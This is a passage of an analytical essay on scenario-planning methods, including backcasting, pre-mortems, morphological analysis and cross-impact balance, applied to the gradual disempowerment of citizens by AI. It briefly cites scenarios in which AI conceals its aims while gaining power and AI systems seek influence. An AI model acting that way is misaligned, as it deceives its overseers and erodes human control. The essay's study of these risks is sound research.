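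LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect grew as the scenarios became more detailed and was greater for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. When somebody pointed out the error, hedgehogs tended to return to their original figures, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise.

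The exercise also led experts to raise their estimates for events that did not happen. Econlib presents this simply as a loss of accuracy, whereas LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, which seems fairer for an experiment about two countries. Canada stayed together, but an expert who gave its break-up a 20% chance may still have been right to do so. The finding about sums is more secure because probabilities for mutually exclusive futures cannot add up to 158%, however events turn out.

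A workshop could correct the total by dividing every answer by 1.58, so that a future rated at 40% would drop to 25%. But that assumes every rating rose by the same proportion, and LeCompte's account suggests that ratings rise more for futures involving change. This is a problem for studying slow disempowerment, because participants would probably spend most of the day on detailed accounts of institutions losing control and very little on one in which the institutions manage to get by.

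### Should a scenario carry a probability?

Climate researchers have argued publicly for more than two decades about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, based on four storylines about how the world might develop. The IPCC declined to say which scenarios were more likely. A year later, it used a range of those scenarios and several climate models to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100.

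The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers needed to know how likely the dangerous end of that range was, and that if the experts did not tell them, they would make their own guesses. They might, for instance, treat every scenario as equally likely, even though the scenarios were never presented that way. Schneider also showed that the apparent chance of crossing a given danger level depended heavily on which scenarios and climate models were combined.

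Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* the same year. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, whereas the twenty-first century will happen only once. Social trends also depend on one another, so an analyst cannot combine them freely. For example, low fertility rarely goes with high infant mortality. They feared that Schneider's approach would replace real uncertainty with numbers that reflected only experts' opinions.

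Their point about interdependence is correct, but it supports using conditional probabilities rather than abandoning probabilities. The point about frequencies would rule out probabilities for any one-off event, including elections, yet forecasters estimate these probabilities all the time. With enough such questions, scoring rules, which reward accurate probabilities, can show whose estimates deserve trust. The objection is much stronger for a question about 2100, because no forecaster has a track record on questions that far ahead.

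Granger Morgan and David Keith took up the dispute again in *Climatic Change* in 2008, using evidence from psychology. They argued that detailed storylines make their users overconfident and lead them to consider too narrow a range of futures. Their criticism also applies to omitting probabilities, since a vivid storyline can feel likely even without one.

Part of the disagreement disappears once people specify what the probability refers to. The chance that the world follows any one detailed path is practically zero, so asking for the probability of a complete scenario is pointless. A probability is useful when it covers a broad class of futures. "AI profits supply more than half of the state's revenue in 2050" covers the tax-base example and every other path to the same outcome. An economist could reasonably refuse to assign a probability to the story about the finance officials but still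 assign one to that statement.

Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin (*Foresight*, 2014) defend plausibility as a separate standard. They argue that plausibility and probability have different histories and purposes, so nobody should treat a plausible scenario as a failed forecast. A scenario can be useful because it makes people uncomfortable with their usual assumptions. Demanding a probability may push them back towards the futures they already expect.

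The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives planners similar advice. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without waiting to agree on how likely it is, and the report recommends the same approach to AGI forecasts. It advises planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, particularly those nobody has prepared enough for. It also points out that a decision-maker who is given a 20% forecast for an event learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

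This is good advice for a war over Taiwan, where planners roughly know what they would be preparing for. It helps less in choosing among a hundred slow scenarios that are all plausible and consequential. Authors can also make a story seem plausible by writing more. Professional forecasters judged a diplomatic break three times as likely when the story included a Russian invasion of Poland, and including the finance officials probably makes the tax-base example seem more likely too. Plausibility is more useful for rejecting stories, such as those that contradict themselves or need people to ignore their own interests for no reason. A minister cannot use it to decide which of the remaining stories deserves money, and British officials face the same difficulty because they give no likelihoods for chronic risks.

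### How readers turn a story into a forecast

Schneider was right to worry that readers would supply the missing probabilities themselves. A later set of climate scenarios included RCP8.5, which had very high emissions. Many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", as though it were the most likely future. In a 2020 article in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop using that label for it.

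*AI 2027* had a similar problem, although Kokotajlo and colleagues were much more willing to talk about probabilities. On 22 November 2025, they added a note to the scenario's front page "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive. When they published the scenario, 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and their medians were somewhat later.

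The mode and the median can be years apart. A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 48% spread thinly over later years or never. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. This forecaster could honestly write a story in which AGI arrives in 2027 while believing there was an 80% chance that it would come later or not at all.

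The scenario's presentation was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. The front page calls the scenario its authors' "best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as their goal, and the title is a year. People who took that year as a firm prediction will treat the end of 2027 as a test of the whole story, but the invented forecaster would expect AGI not to arrive in 2027.

Dates are even more misleading in slow scenarios, because the outcome may never happen. Suppose an author gives the tax-base end-state a 20% chance of ever arriving. The author can still name a most likely year, perhaps 2050, and write a detailed story that ends that year. But there is no median year, because the cumulative probability never reaches 50%. A reader who sees only the story and its date can't tell that the author thinks the outcome will probably never happen.

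## Reasoning backwards from a disempowered end-state

In backcasting, the analyst fixes an end-state, a future condition such as the one in the tax-base example, and works back to the steps and conditions that would lead to it. The analyst can do this without knowing whether or when the end-state will arrive.

### How backcasting works

The method comes from energy planning. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the American physicist Amory Lovins described an energy system that a country might want and worked back to the policies it would need. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the approach in *Energy backcasting* (1982), and in *Futures under glass* (1990) he extended it to environmental and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead. Trend forecasts handle such problems poorly because people can deliberately create a future that past trends make unlikely (Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy,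 *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, 2006).

Robinson's 1990 version has six steps. The analyst states the objectives, turns them into specific goals and constraints, describes the present system, lists the outside factors that nobody in the system controls, builds the scenario, and studies its effects. To build the scenario, the analyst reasons backward, listing the conditions the end-state requires, asking what must come before each one, and repeating the question until the answers are choices that somebody could make today.

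*Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) applied a version of this to Zealand, a Danish region of 17 municipalities. The end-state was a region that ran entirely on its own renewable energy in 2050. The paper projected that, without new measures, demand would rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050, but found that the region could produce only 129 petajoules of renewable energy. Efficiency measures could cut demand to 75 petajoules. A path without large energy savings therefore can't reach the end-state, and planners can rule it out without predicting anything about Danish politics.

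The savings are necessary only because the planners required Zealand to supply its own energy. If it could import energy, a path without savings might work. Whether a condition is necessary depends on how the analyst has defined the end-state, and an end-state is much easier to define for energy than for political influence.

### When nobody wants the end-state

Robinson designed backcasting for futures that people want, where finding one workable path is enough. Avoiding a future requires knowing what all the paths to it have in common, because blocking one leaves the others open. A backcast from a feared end-state should therefore produce a list of shared points where those paths could be blocked.

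That list depends on sorting the conditions correctly. A condition is necessary if the end-state cannot occur without it, sufficient if it guarantees the end-state, and helpful if it only makes the end-state more likely. Every fire needs oxygen, so cutting off the oxygen always stops it. A dropped match may be enough to burn down a barn, but banning matches would not prevent fires started by lightning or faulty wiring.

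By the conjunction rule, an end-state can't be more probable than any of its necessary conditions. An economist who gives a 20% chance that AI profits will supply most of a state's revenue in 2050 can't consistently give a higher chance to the tax-base end-state, which requires it.

### The tax-base example in reverse

The table works backwards from an end-state set in 2050, in which AI profits supply most of the state's revenue and elections continue, but citizens can't make the state change course.

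| Condition | Status | How to break it |
|---|---|---|
| The budget cannot survive a restriction on AI | Sufficient to make governments back down, if voters refuse cuts; not necessary, since lobbying could do the same | Build up a reserve, or keep other taxes ready |
| Strikes and refusals by officials no longer stop the state | Necessary | Keep people in jobs the state cannot do without |
| AI profits supply most revenue | Necessary, by definition | Limit how far the state relies on them |
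| The state can tax AI profits, or owns the AI companies | Necessary | Let the profits escape abroad, which could bankrupt the state |
| Every citizen receives an income from AI profits | Helpful | Pay it from several sources |
| Wages and income tax revenue fall | Helpful | Subsidise wages |

The arithmetic suggests that falling wages are not essential, although they look so when the story is told forwards. On the OECD averages for 2023, income tax and social contributions supplied 49.2% of revenue and company taxes 11.9%. Even if all company taxes count as taxes on AI profits, and total revenue stays the same, taxes on AI profits would have to replace more than three-quarters of the taxes on income and work to supply a majority of revenue, which automating most office work might not achieve.

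AI profits could also come to provide most of a state's revenue without any fall in wages, if total revenue grew by at least 76% and all the growth came from AI. The state could then give up all its AI revenue and still collect 88% of what it collects today. It would be unable to do so only if it had let pensions and other commitments grow with its revenue. AI's share of revenue is therefore a poor measure of dependence unless the analyst also looks at what the state has promised to pay.

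Job losses still matter for a different reason. While the state needs people to staff its power stations, hospitals and police, they can stop it from functioning by refusing to work. AI has to replace people in that work before citizens lose all their power over the state. In the forward story, falling wages and replaceable workers are a single development, but a government could fix the first without fixing the second. Wage subsidies would keep income tax coming in, but a strike by subsidised workers whose jobs nobody needed would achieve nothing.

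A necessary condition can be a bad place to intervene. Stopping the state from taxing AI profits would block this path to disempowerment, but it would leave pensions unpaid. Building a reserve to replace the revenue if it were lost looks better. If AI supplied half of revenue, covering its loss for five years would take two and a half years' total revenue, or about 85% of GDP at the OECD's average level of taxation. Norway has saved far more than that from oil. However, the largest shareholdings of Norway's fund have recently included Nvidia and Microsoft, and a reserve invested that way would lose value just when a government restricted AI and needed the money.

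A parliament could decide now whether the proceeds of a future AI tax would pay for yearly spending or go into a reserve, and what the reserve could buy. The backward analysis suggests that this rule might matter as much as how early the tax begins. The rule would help little if governments backed down because AI companies had captured the ruling party.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

The pre-mortem applies backward reasoning to a plan. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts it with ordinary criticism, in which a team asks what might go wrong. In a pre-mortem, the leader announces that the project has failed badly and asks what went wrong. Team members separately write down reasons for the failure, including any they would normally keep quiet about, and then read them out in turn. The manager uses the list to improve the plan.

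Klein supported the pre-mortem with the widely repeated claim that imagining an event has already happened increases the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The claim refers to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who separated two things that a pre-mortem combines, setting the event in the past and treating it as certain. Setting it in the past made little difference, but when people took the event as certain, they explained it at greater length and gave a higher proportion of specific incidents as reasons. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, certainty produced about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. The study therefore does not support Klein's claim that people identify reasons more correctly.

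The preference for specific incidents could be a drawback for risks that build up without any single event. A team told that citizens had lost control of the state by 2050 might think of a cyberattack or a corrupt minister before it thought of the combined effect of 20 budgets that were each reasonable.

Most later tests measured confidence. Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for handling a security breach. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task (d = 0.81, conventionally a large effect). A second experiment, with 43 students,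 found no significant difference between people working alone and in groups, though a test that small could easily fail to detect one.

Lower confidence helps only if people were overconfident. A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff came closer to testing whether pre-mortems find real problems. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. They had 45 minutes to find risks, using either a pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. Expert judges found that the pre-mortem teams listed more risks that were both creative and plausible. Those teams were also better at spotting the rare problems that planners had missed in the real case on which the exercise was based. Nobody can check a list of disempowerment risks against a real case in this way.

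*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), the largest set of studies, reports less favourable results. Its studies tested 2,345 people on sports predictions, health goals and word puzzles. Pre-mortems again reduced confidence, but they also led people to blame imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. People who did a pre-mortem were no more likely to take action to improve their results.

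A finance ministry could run a pre-mortem on the AI tax, but whoever leads it would have to define failure carefully. In the tax-base example, the tax raises as much money as intended, so a team told only that "the tax failed" would probably list causes of a revenue shortfall. Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that even with the right definition, officials might blame foreign competition or the AI companies and overlook their own advice to drop the restriction.

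### Working back from a future nobody chose

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, has tried backcasting from AI futures that its participants had not picked as goals. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller et al., 2025) describes a two-day workshop with 21 experts, 15 of them from outside CEPS. The organisers prepared outline scenarios for 2045 from two grids, one about global politics and research, the other about AI progress and work. The experts worked in two groups, one for each grid, and filled in the scenarios on the first day, partly by writing "headlines from 2045".

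The groups then checked each other's logic by putting blue stickers on details that followed from the scenario's drivers and red stickers on details that didn't. Several groups refined or substantially changed their scenarios in response. The exercise tested whether the details fitted the assumptions, which many scenario writers never check, but it could not test whether the assumptions were likely.

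Participants also voted on which scenarios belonged together, and the organisers built two futures from the results. One combined global coordination and market-led research with rapid AI progress and mass automation. The other combined fragmented governance and state-led research with slow progress and AI that mostly assists workers. The organisers deliberately paired coordination with mass automation because the more obvious pairing would have produced a utopia and a dystopia. This probably improved the discussion, but it also meant that the end-states partly reflected the organisers' taste.

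On the second day, participants worked back from these futures to policies that would give Europe a strong AI sector. Aires Gomes and colleagues remark that this was "conceptually difficult" because the participants were not working with a desired future. The task in effect had two end-states, a world in 2045 that everyone had to accept and a successful Europe within it. Participants had to take mass displacement as given, so they could not ask where someone might have prevented it. They listed policies that would help people adapt to it and sorted them by difficulty, from tax incentives for retraining, which they considered fairly easy, to sharing out the gains from AI, which they considered hard and slow.

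Parts of the discussion came close to the tax-base example. Participants proposed a basic income paid for by taxes on AI profits or robots, and asked whether it would empower people or make them dependent. They did not settle who should run it. *Through the silicon crystal ball* (Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller, 2026) mentions that AI itself could manage the distribution, although whoever controlled the AI might resist. Using AI this way would also remove some of the officials whose refusal can still stop a government.

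The scenario closest to gradual disempowerment combined slow AI progress with automation. Participants warned that Europe might "sleepwalk" through it, as gradual change dulled political attention until the consequences were hard to reverse. The scenario did not reach the second day, and neither bundled future used that combination.

### Is *AI 2040* a backcast?

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a scenario for a future it does want. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) calls this scenario "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

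That aim matches Robinson's, since the scenario describes how people could reach a future they want. But a writer can pursue it while plotting the story forwards. Wilson and colleagues note that even studies labelled as backcasts sometimes outline the path from the present with the end-point in mind. A reader can test any such path by removing a step and asking whether the end can still be reached.

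One commenter on the announcement, Tóth Csaba, in effect did this. He objected that the plan assumes American leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence by 2028, and that it leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies. In the first objection, he identifies a condition that may be necessary and asks how it could come about. In the second, he proposes another path. Omitting a path does little damage to a recommendation, which needs only one that works, but it would be serious in a plan to prevent something. The political assumptions matter more here, because the team had abandoned a similar ending for *AI 2027* when it couldn't find realistic political assumptions for it.

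*AI 2040* also shows that a desired end-state can closely resemble a feared one. According to a footnote that another commenter quotes, the world economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, and a "Citizen's Dividend" helps make the average person about 200 times richer. Citizens in the tax-base example also live on a payment made possible by AI. To tell the two futures apart, an analyst would need to know who could end the dividend and whether citizens could prevent that.

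### When one path looks inevitable

People who know how something turned out tend to believe they could have seen it coming. Backcasting may encourage an imagined version of this hindsight bias, because the analyst has already assumed the outcome. To an analyst looking back from 2050, the AI tax seems to be the mistake that made citizens lose their influence, even if such a tax rarely leads to that outcome. Suppose 100 countries tax AI profits heavily, and five of them reach the tax-base end-state while the other 95 stay under their citizens' control. The probability of the tax given the end-state is 100%, but the probability of the end-state given the tax is only 5%.

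One remedy is to stop at each step and explain how things could have gone differently. The psychologists Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs recommend this for real events, according to the Kellogg School of Management (2012). An analyst might describe how the newly elected government could have kept its promise by borrowing for three years, or how voters could have accepted a smaller income. Two or three good alternatives are probably better than ten, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may conclude from the difficulty that the outcome was inevitable.

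Another risk is that the analyst finds one path and mistakes its steps for necessary conditions. Mander, Bows and colleagues (2008), in *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios*, developed several pathways to the same end-state, a 60% cut in British carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. To do the same for a feared end-state, separate groups could each work backwards from it without seeing the others' paths. A condition that appears in every path may be necessary, or the groups may share a blind spot. A single coherent path without the condition shows that it isn't necessary. For example, a state that owned its AI companies could fund itself from their dividends without taxing them, so a rule that put only AI tax revenue into a reserve would not cover that path.

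Analysts can also check the result by reasoning forwards. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) includes both directions in its method for tracing how AI systems could harm society. In the tax-base example, analysts would start from the AI tax and ask where else it could lead, including to the outcome in the 95 countries that keep control.

None of these checks helps if the analyst starts from the wrong end-state. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises planners to map a range of possible futures in a separate exercise before they backcast, so that the future they choose isn't simply today projected forwards. A feared future needs the same precaution. The tax-base end-state resembles today's oil states with AI in place of oil, but citizens could also lose their influence in a state unlike any of them.

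## Morphological analysis and cross-impact balance

Morphological analysis is a way to list possible end-states before anyone chooses one to work back from. The analyst picks several drivers, gives each a few possible states, forms every combination, and removes any with two incompatible states. Cross-impact balance, a related method, also scores how strongly each state promotes or hinders the others.

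### Comparing states in pairs

Fritz Zwicky, an astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed morphological analysis in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) traces its spread from engineering design to policy analysis and creative writing.

The main difficulty is the number of combinations. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) gives the example of seven drivers with six states each, which form 279,936 combinations. Nobody could read them all, so analysts compare the states two at a time. If two states can't coexist, analysts discard every combination that contains both.

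With n drivers of k states each, there are kⁿ combinations but only k² × n(n − 1)/2 pairs to judge.

| Drivers | States per driver | Combinations | Pairs to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 40 |
| 9 | 2 | 512 | 144 |
| 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 375 |
| 7 | 6 | 279,936 | 756 |

Comparing pairs takes far less work than reading every combination when the grid is large, though with five yes-or-no drivers it would be quicker to read them all. According to Ritchey, the comparison typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations. Each judgement therefore matters a great deal. With yes-or-no drivers, striking out a single pair removes a quarter of all combinations, which is 128 out of 512 if there are nine drivers.

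Ritchey allows three grounds for striking out a pair. The first is logical contradiction: in the tax-base example, AI profits can't supply most of the state's revenue if the state neither taxes those profits nor owns any AI companies. The second is that the pair is very implausible in practice, as when AI does most paid work but wage taxes still supply most revenue. The third is a value judgement, for instance that a democratic government shouldn't plan for a future without elections. Ritchey advises using value judgements with care and labelling them clearly, because readers may otherwise mistake an unwelcome future for an impossible one.

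Comparing drivers in pairs can't detect a conflict that arises only when three are combined. For example, a state might pay every citizen a generous income, keep taxes low and avoid borrowing. Any two of these may be compatible, but the state can't do all three unless it has another source of money.

### How the British government chose its scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used morphological analysis to develop its AI scenarios in 2023. According to its report *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), GO-Science identified 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five drivers: how capable AI is, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Each driver had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations.

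The team compared each outcome with every outcome of the other drivers and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting enough. More than 70 experts contributed to the project through workshops and reviews, but GO-Science does not state how many of them voted.

The consistency test removed 19 combinations, and a vote on what was interesting removed another eight that had passed the test. A future in which citizens slowly lose influence while services improve seems likely to do badly in such a vote. The methodology chapter also doesn't list the incompatible pairs, so an outsider can't dispute them one by one.

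GO-Science deliberately left out benign futures. Its scenarios assume no new government action, so that officials can test policies against them, and most of the experts consulted thought that avoiding the risks would require such action. This is reasonable for testing policies, but the five troubling scenarios are therefore not evidence that most AI futures are troubling.

The Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios in June 2026. It states that it used the same methodology, but describes the pairwise test and the vote only for the 2023 set. For the update, it separated job displacement from adoption, which made six drivers, and scored each from 1 to 5. The published account doesn't mention a full pairwise test, which would have required 375 judgements.

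The 2023 test can't replace it, because the office changed the combinations. Four of the five new scenarios are revisions of old ones. In the scenario now called Take-Off, the safety score fell from 4 to 1, and in Transformation Economy the adoption score rose from 3 to 5. The access score for a third scenario, Slow Burn, is 3 in the narrative but 2 in the annex that explains the changes.

A strict pairwise test might have rejected Take-Off, which combines the lowest score for security with the highest for job displacement. According to the office's evidence annex, people are likely to give insecure AI less autonomy, which would limit the number of jobs it replaces. But another driver makes the combination believable in the narrative. The United States and China are racing each other, and the AI conceals its aims, so people hand it power despite the danger. Ruling out the pair would have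 removed this scenario and 624 other combinations.

### What the Centre for Future Generations left out

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could affect major decisions about AI, although its published lists contain only 22. It kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped factors it considered "upstream", which mattered mainly by influencing the chosen nine, and "downstream", which followed from the nine.

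The Centre treated both job loss and rapid uptake of AI as "downstream". It reasoned that job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are, which is partly captured by one of its nine drivers, the automation of AI research. Leaving out job loss may be sensible when the subject is a race between AI developers, but the tax-base example begins with job loss. The British scenarios also suggest that job loss deserves separate treatment, because two of them have the same AI capability score of 3 but job displacement scores of 2 and 4. If both are plausible, capability alone doesn't determine how many people lose their jobs.

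The nine drivers were yes-or-no questions, so their answers could be combined in 512 ways. The Centre then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and explained four exclusions.

| Excluded combination | Main reason |
|---|---|
| AI does not automate AI research, and nobody knows how to align very advanced AI | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable |
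| One developer is far ahead, the American lead over China is narrow, and there is no global agreement | The first two can't both be true |
| Powerful AI models are free to download, and no large-scale misuse follows | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policy |
| The United States and China race for AI, but AI does not automate AI research | Governments would not treat AI as a security priority |

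Applied exactly, these exclusions leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The Centre reduced these to about ten typical scenarios by grouping those that seemed similar and identifying the "must-have" groups. It had expected to end up with about ten because more might overwhelm readers. Most of this narrowing therefore depended on what the team considered similar or important enough, and a different team could have chosen a different ten.

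The exclusion of harmless open models is the most misleading. The Centre says it left this combination out on grounds of relevance, not likelihood, but readers who see powerful open models only in stories about misuse may well conclude that misuse always follows. The printed code for this exclusion is also reversed, so a programmer who followed it would delete the futures with weak safeguards, which the Centre wanted to keep.

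The exclusion concerning the front-runner depends on the definition of a narrow American lead, which is inconsistent. The list of drivers defines it as less than a year, while the explanation of the exclusion describes it as at least a year. An American company can be a year ahead of everyone while its lead over China is narrow under the second definition, but not under the first. Comparing the states in pairs exposes this inconsistency, and Ritchey considers the discovery of poorly defined concepts a major benefit of such comparisons.

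Excluding an early race is doubtful for a different reason. Governments can race for a capability nobody has yet, as the United States did when it started its atomic bomb project. The alignment exclusion also goes too far. If alignment matters less in futures with slower AI, the Centre could have merged the versions with and without solved alignment. Instead, it kept only the slow futures where somebody has solved it, which may rule out something like Christiano's slow failure, in which fairly ordinary AI systems pursue whatever people can measure.

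The Centre turned its ten draft narratives into five scenarios using feedback from 20 experts. The drafts had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict. Some of the feedback suggested that a long standoff was also possible, so the final arms race scenario has both endings. Although the nine drivers were meant to avoid the limits of a two-axis grid, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) still presents the five scenarios on one as a guide for readers. The axes are the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is, and the paper describes the positions as approximate.

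One of the endings, "A Bright Winter", describes a world where AI is cheap and widely shared and no disaster occurs. It therefore brings back something close to the harmless open future that the filter had removed, although its shared models are older or smaller.

Neither the Centre nor GO-Science estimated how likely its scenarios were. *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control* (2023), an earlier morphological study by Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey, surveyed experts from the public and private sectors on the likelihood and impact of different conditions. The experts were more confident about a future with many interacting AI systems than about one with a single very powerful agent. They were also concerned about alignment failures and AI systems that seek influence.

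A survey of this kind makes expert opinion visible, unlike a vote on interesting scenarios. But rating conditions separately doesn't give the probability that they occur together. If experts give each of two conditions a 60% chance, the chance of both could be from 20% to 60%, depending on how the conditions are linked.

### Adding up the influences

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balance in 2001 and published a full account in 2006. Earlier forms of cross-impact analysis, dating from 1968, also collected experts' judgements about how factors influence one another. Critics objected to building complex calculations on such judgements, whereas cross-impact balance only requires adding scores and comparing the totals.

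Experts score how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Unlike the comparison in morphological analysis, these scores have a direction, so the influence of jobs on taxes can differ from that of taxes on jobs. To test a scenario, the analyst takes one driver at a time and adds up the scores that each of its states receives from the states chosen for the other drivers. The scenario is consistent if no driver has an alternative state with a higher total than the chosen one:

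total for the chosen state ≥ total for every other state of the same driver

Ties count as consistent. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates the rule with five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 combinations are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree with the statement while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same view in both, although neither directly influences the other, so a panel comparing opinions in pairs would have had little reason to link them.

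Adding up influences also handles cases like Take-Off better. Poor security makes job displacement less likely, but very capable AI and wide adoption make it more likely. The combination can still be consistent if those two influences outweigh the effect of poor security.

### The tax-base example as a matrix

The table applies the method to three drivers from the tax-base example: who does most paid work, what supplies most of the government's revenue, and whether citizens can make the government change course. The scores are invented. Each score is the push towards the state named at the top of its column, and the alternative state gets the same number with the opposite sign.

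| If this is true | AI does most paid work | AI profits supply most revenue | Citizens can't change the state's course |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do most paid work | – | −3 | −2 |
| AI does most paid work | – | +3 | +2 |
| Taxes on work supply most revenue | −2 | – | −1 |
| AI profits supply most revenue | +2 | – | +1 |
| Citizens can change the state's course | −1 | +1 | – |
| Citizens can't change the state's course | +1 | −1 | – |

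The scoring rests on the assumption that a state protects its sources of revenue. Citizens have less power over the state when it no longer needs their work or taxes. Citizens with influence push for some limits on AI but also for taxes on its profits. When they lack that influence, AI companies can resist taxes more easily.

In the tax-base end-state, AI doing most work scores 3 (2 + 1), AI profits score 2 (3 − 1), and weak citizens score 3 (2 + 1). Each alternative scores the negative of that total, so every chosen state scores higher than its alternative and the scenario is consistent. If citizens instead keep their influence while AI does most work and supplies most revenue, the chosen states for work and revenue still score higher than their alternatives, at 1 and 4. But weak citizens score 3 and influential citizens score −3, so this scenario is inconsistent.

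Only two of the eight combinations pass. The other is roughly the present arrangement, in which people do most of the work, taxes on work fund the state, and citizens have influence. In ordinary morphological analysis, a cautious panel might reject only the pairing in which AI does most of the work but taxes on work supply most of the revenue. That would leave six combinations, including the one in which citizens stay in charge of an AI-funded state.

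The matrix also helps show which disagreements matter. Norway's experience suggests that a state can live partly on resource income without ignoring its voters, so one expert might change both scores for revenue's effect on citizens to 0. The total for weak citizens in the end-state falls from 3 to 2, but the same two scenarios remain consistent. Under these scores, the evidence from Norway isn't enough to make the hopeful scenario consistent, because Norway still needs its people to work.

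Another expert might believe that citizens' influence rests on votes, laws and habits that would outlast the state's need for citizens. That expert would set the effect of work on citizens' influence to 0. The totals for strong and weak influence would then tie at zero, and four scenarios would be consistent, including the hopeful one. Adding courts as a fourth driver could have a similar effect. If courts protected voters' powers with a strength of 3, the total for weak influence would fall to zero.

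The method has shown that the result depends on whether democratic institutions would survive if the state no longer needed its people, but it hasn't settled that question. Under these scores, the dispute over oil states alone doesn't decide the result.

Some differences between experts' scores don't affect the result. Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying every score in one driver's columns by the same positive number leaves the consistent scenarios unchanged, so two panels can get the same scenarios even if one panel's scores are all twice as high as the other's. The scenarios may differ if the panels disagree about which influence is stronger.

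### Who supplies the scores?

In the same paper, Weimer-Jehle proves that for any finite set of scenarios, somebody can construct a matrix that produces exactly that set, adding drivers if necessary. The paper rightly presents this as evidence that the method can represent a very wide range of systems. But it also means that a set of consistent scenarios is no evidence for the scores behind it. An analyst who wanted the tax-base end-state to look unavoidable could find scores that made it look that way.

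Cross-impact balance requires human expert panels to supply many scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) applies the method to Germany's energy transition with 15 drivers of three states each, which produces more than 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores. Ross and Ross point out that scenario projects usually rely on small groups of hand-picked experts, that dominant people can sway the outcome, and that few projects record dissent.

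To solve this, they had one AI model play five experts, who argued about each item and had to reach agreement. In later stages, simulated panels chose a pathway and turned it into numbers. The transcripts exceed 250,000 words, so a critic can trace any score back to the reasons given for it, which is rare in scenario work. However, five characters played by one model share its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who formed their views independently. A human panel could keep the same records without giving up that independence.

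The study handled uncertainty about the scores more convincingly. The simulated panel rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5, and the software then varied the scores at random over 10,000 runs, changing the least certain ones most. This helps identify fragile scenarios, which survive only when every score is exactly right.

Suppose a panel did this for the tax-base example and had very little confidence in the two scores that make citizens weak. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, the spread that Ross and Ross assign to the lowest confidence rating, the total would favour influential citizens in about 8% of runs. That 8% describes the panel's uncertainty about its own scores, not the probability that citizens will keep their influence, because the panel could be confident and wrong.

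A scenario's consistency doesn't show how probable it is. The two consistent scenarios in the matrix may not be equally likely, and one that narrowly fails could still happen. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, consider cross-impact methods without probabilities problematic for assessing risk. Risk assessors usually want an estimate that may be too high but won't be too low. Discarding a dangerous scenario because it fails by one point treats its probability as zero, which risks the underestimate they most want to avoid.

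### End-states without the path between them

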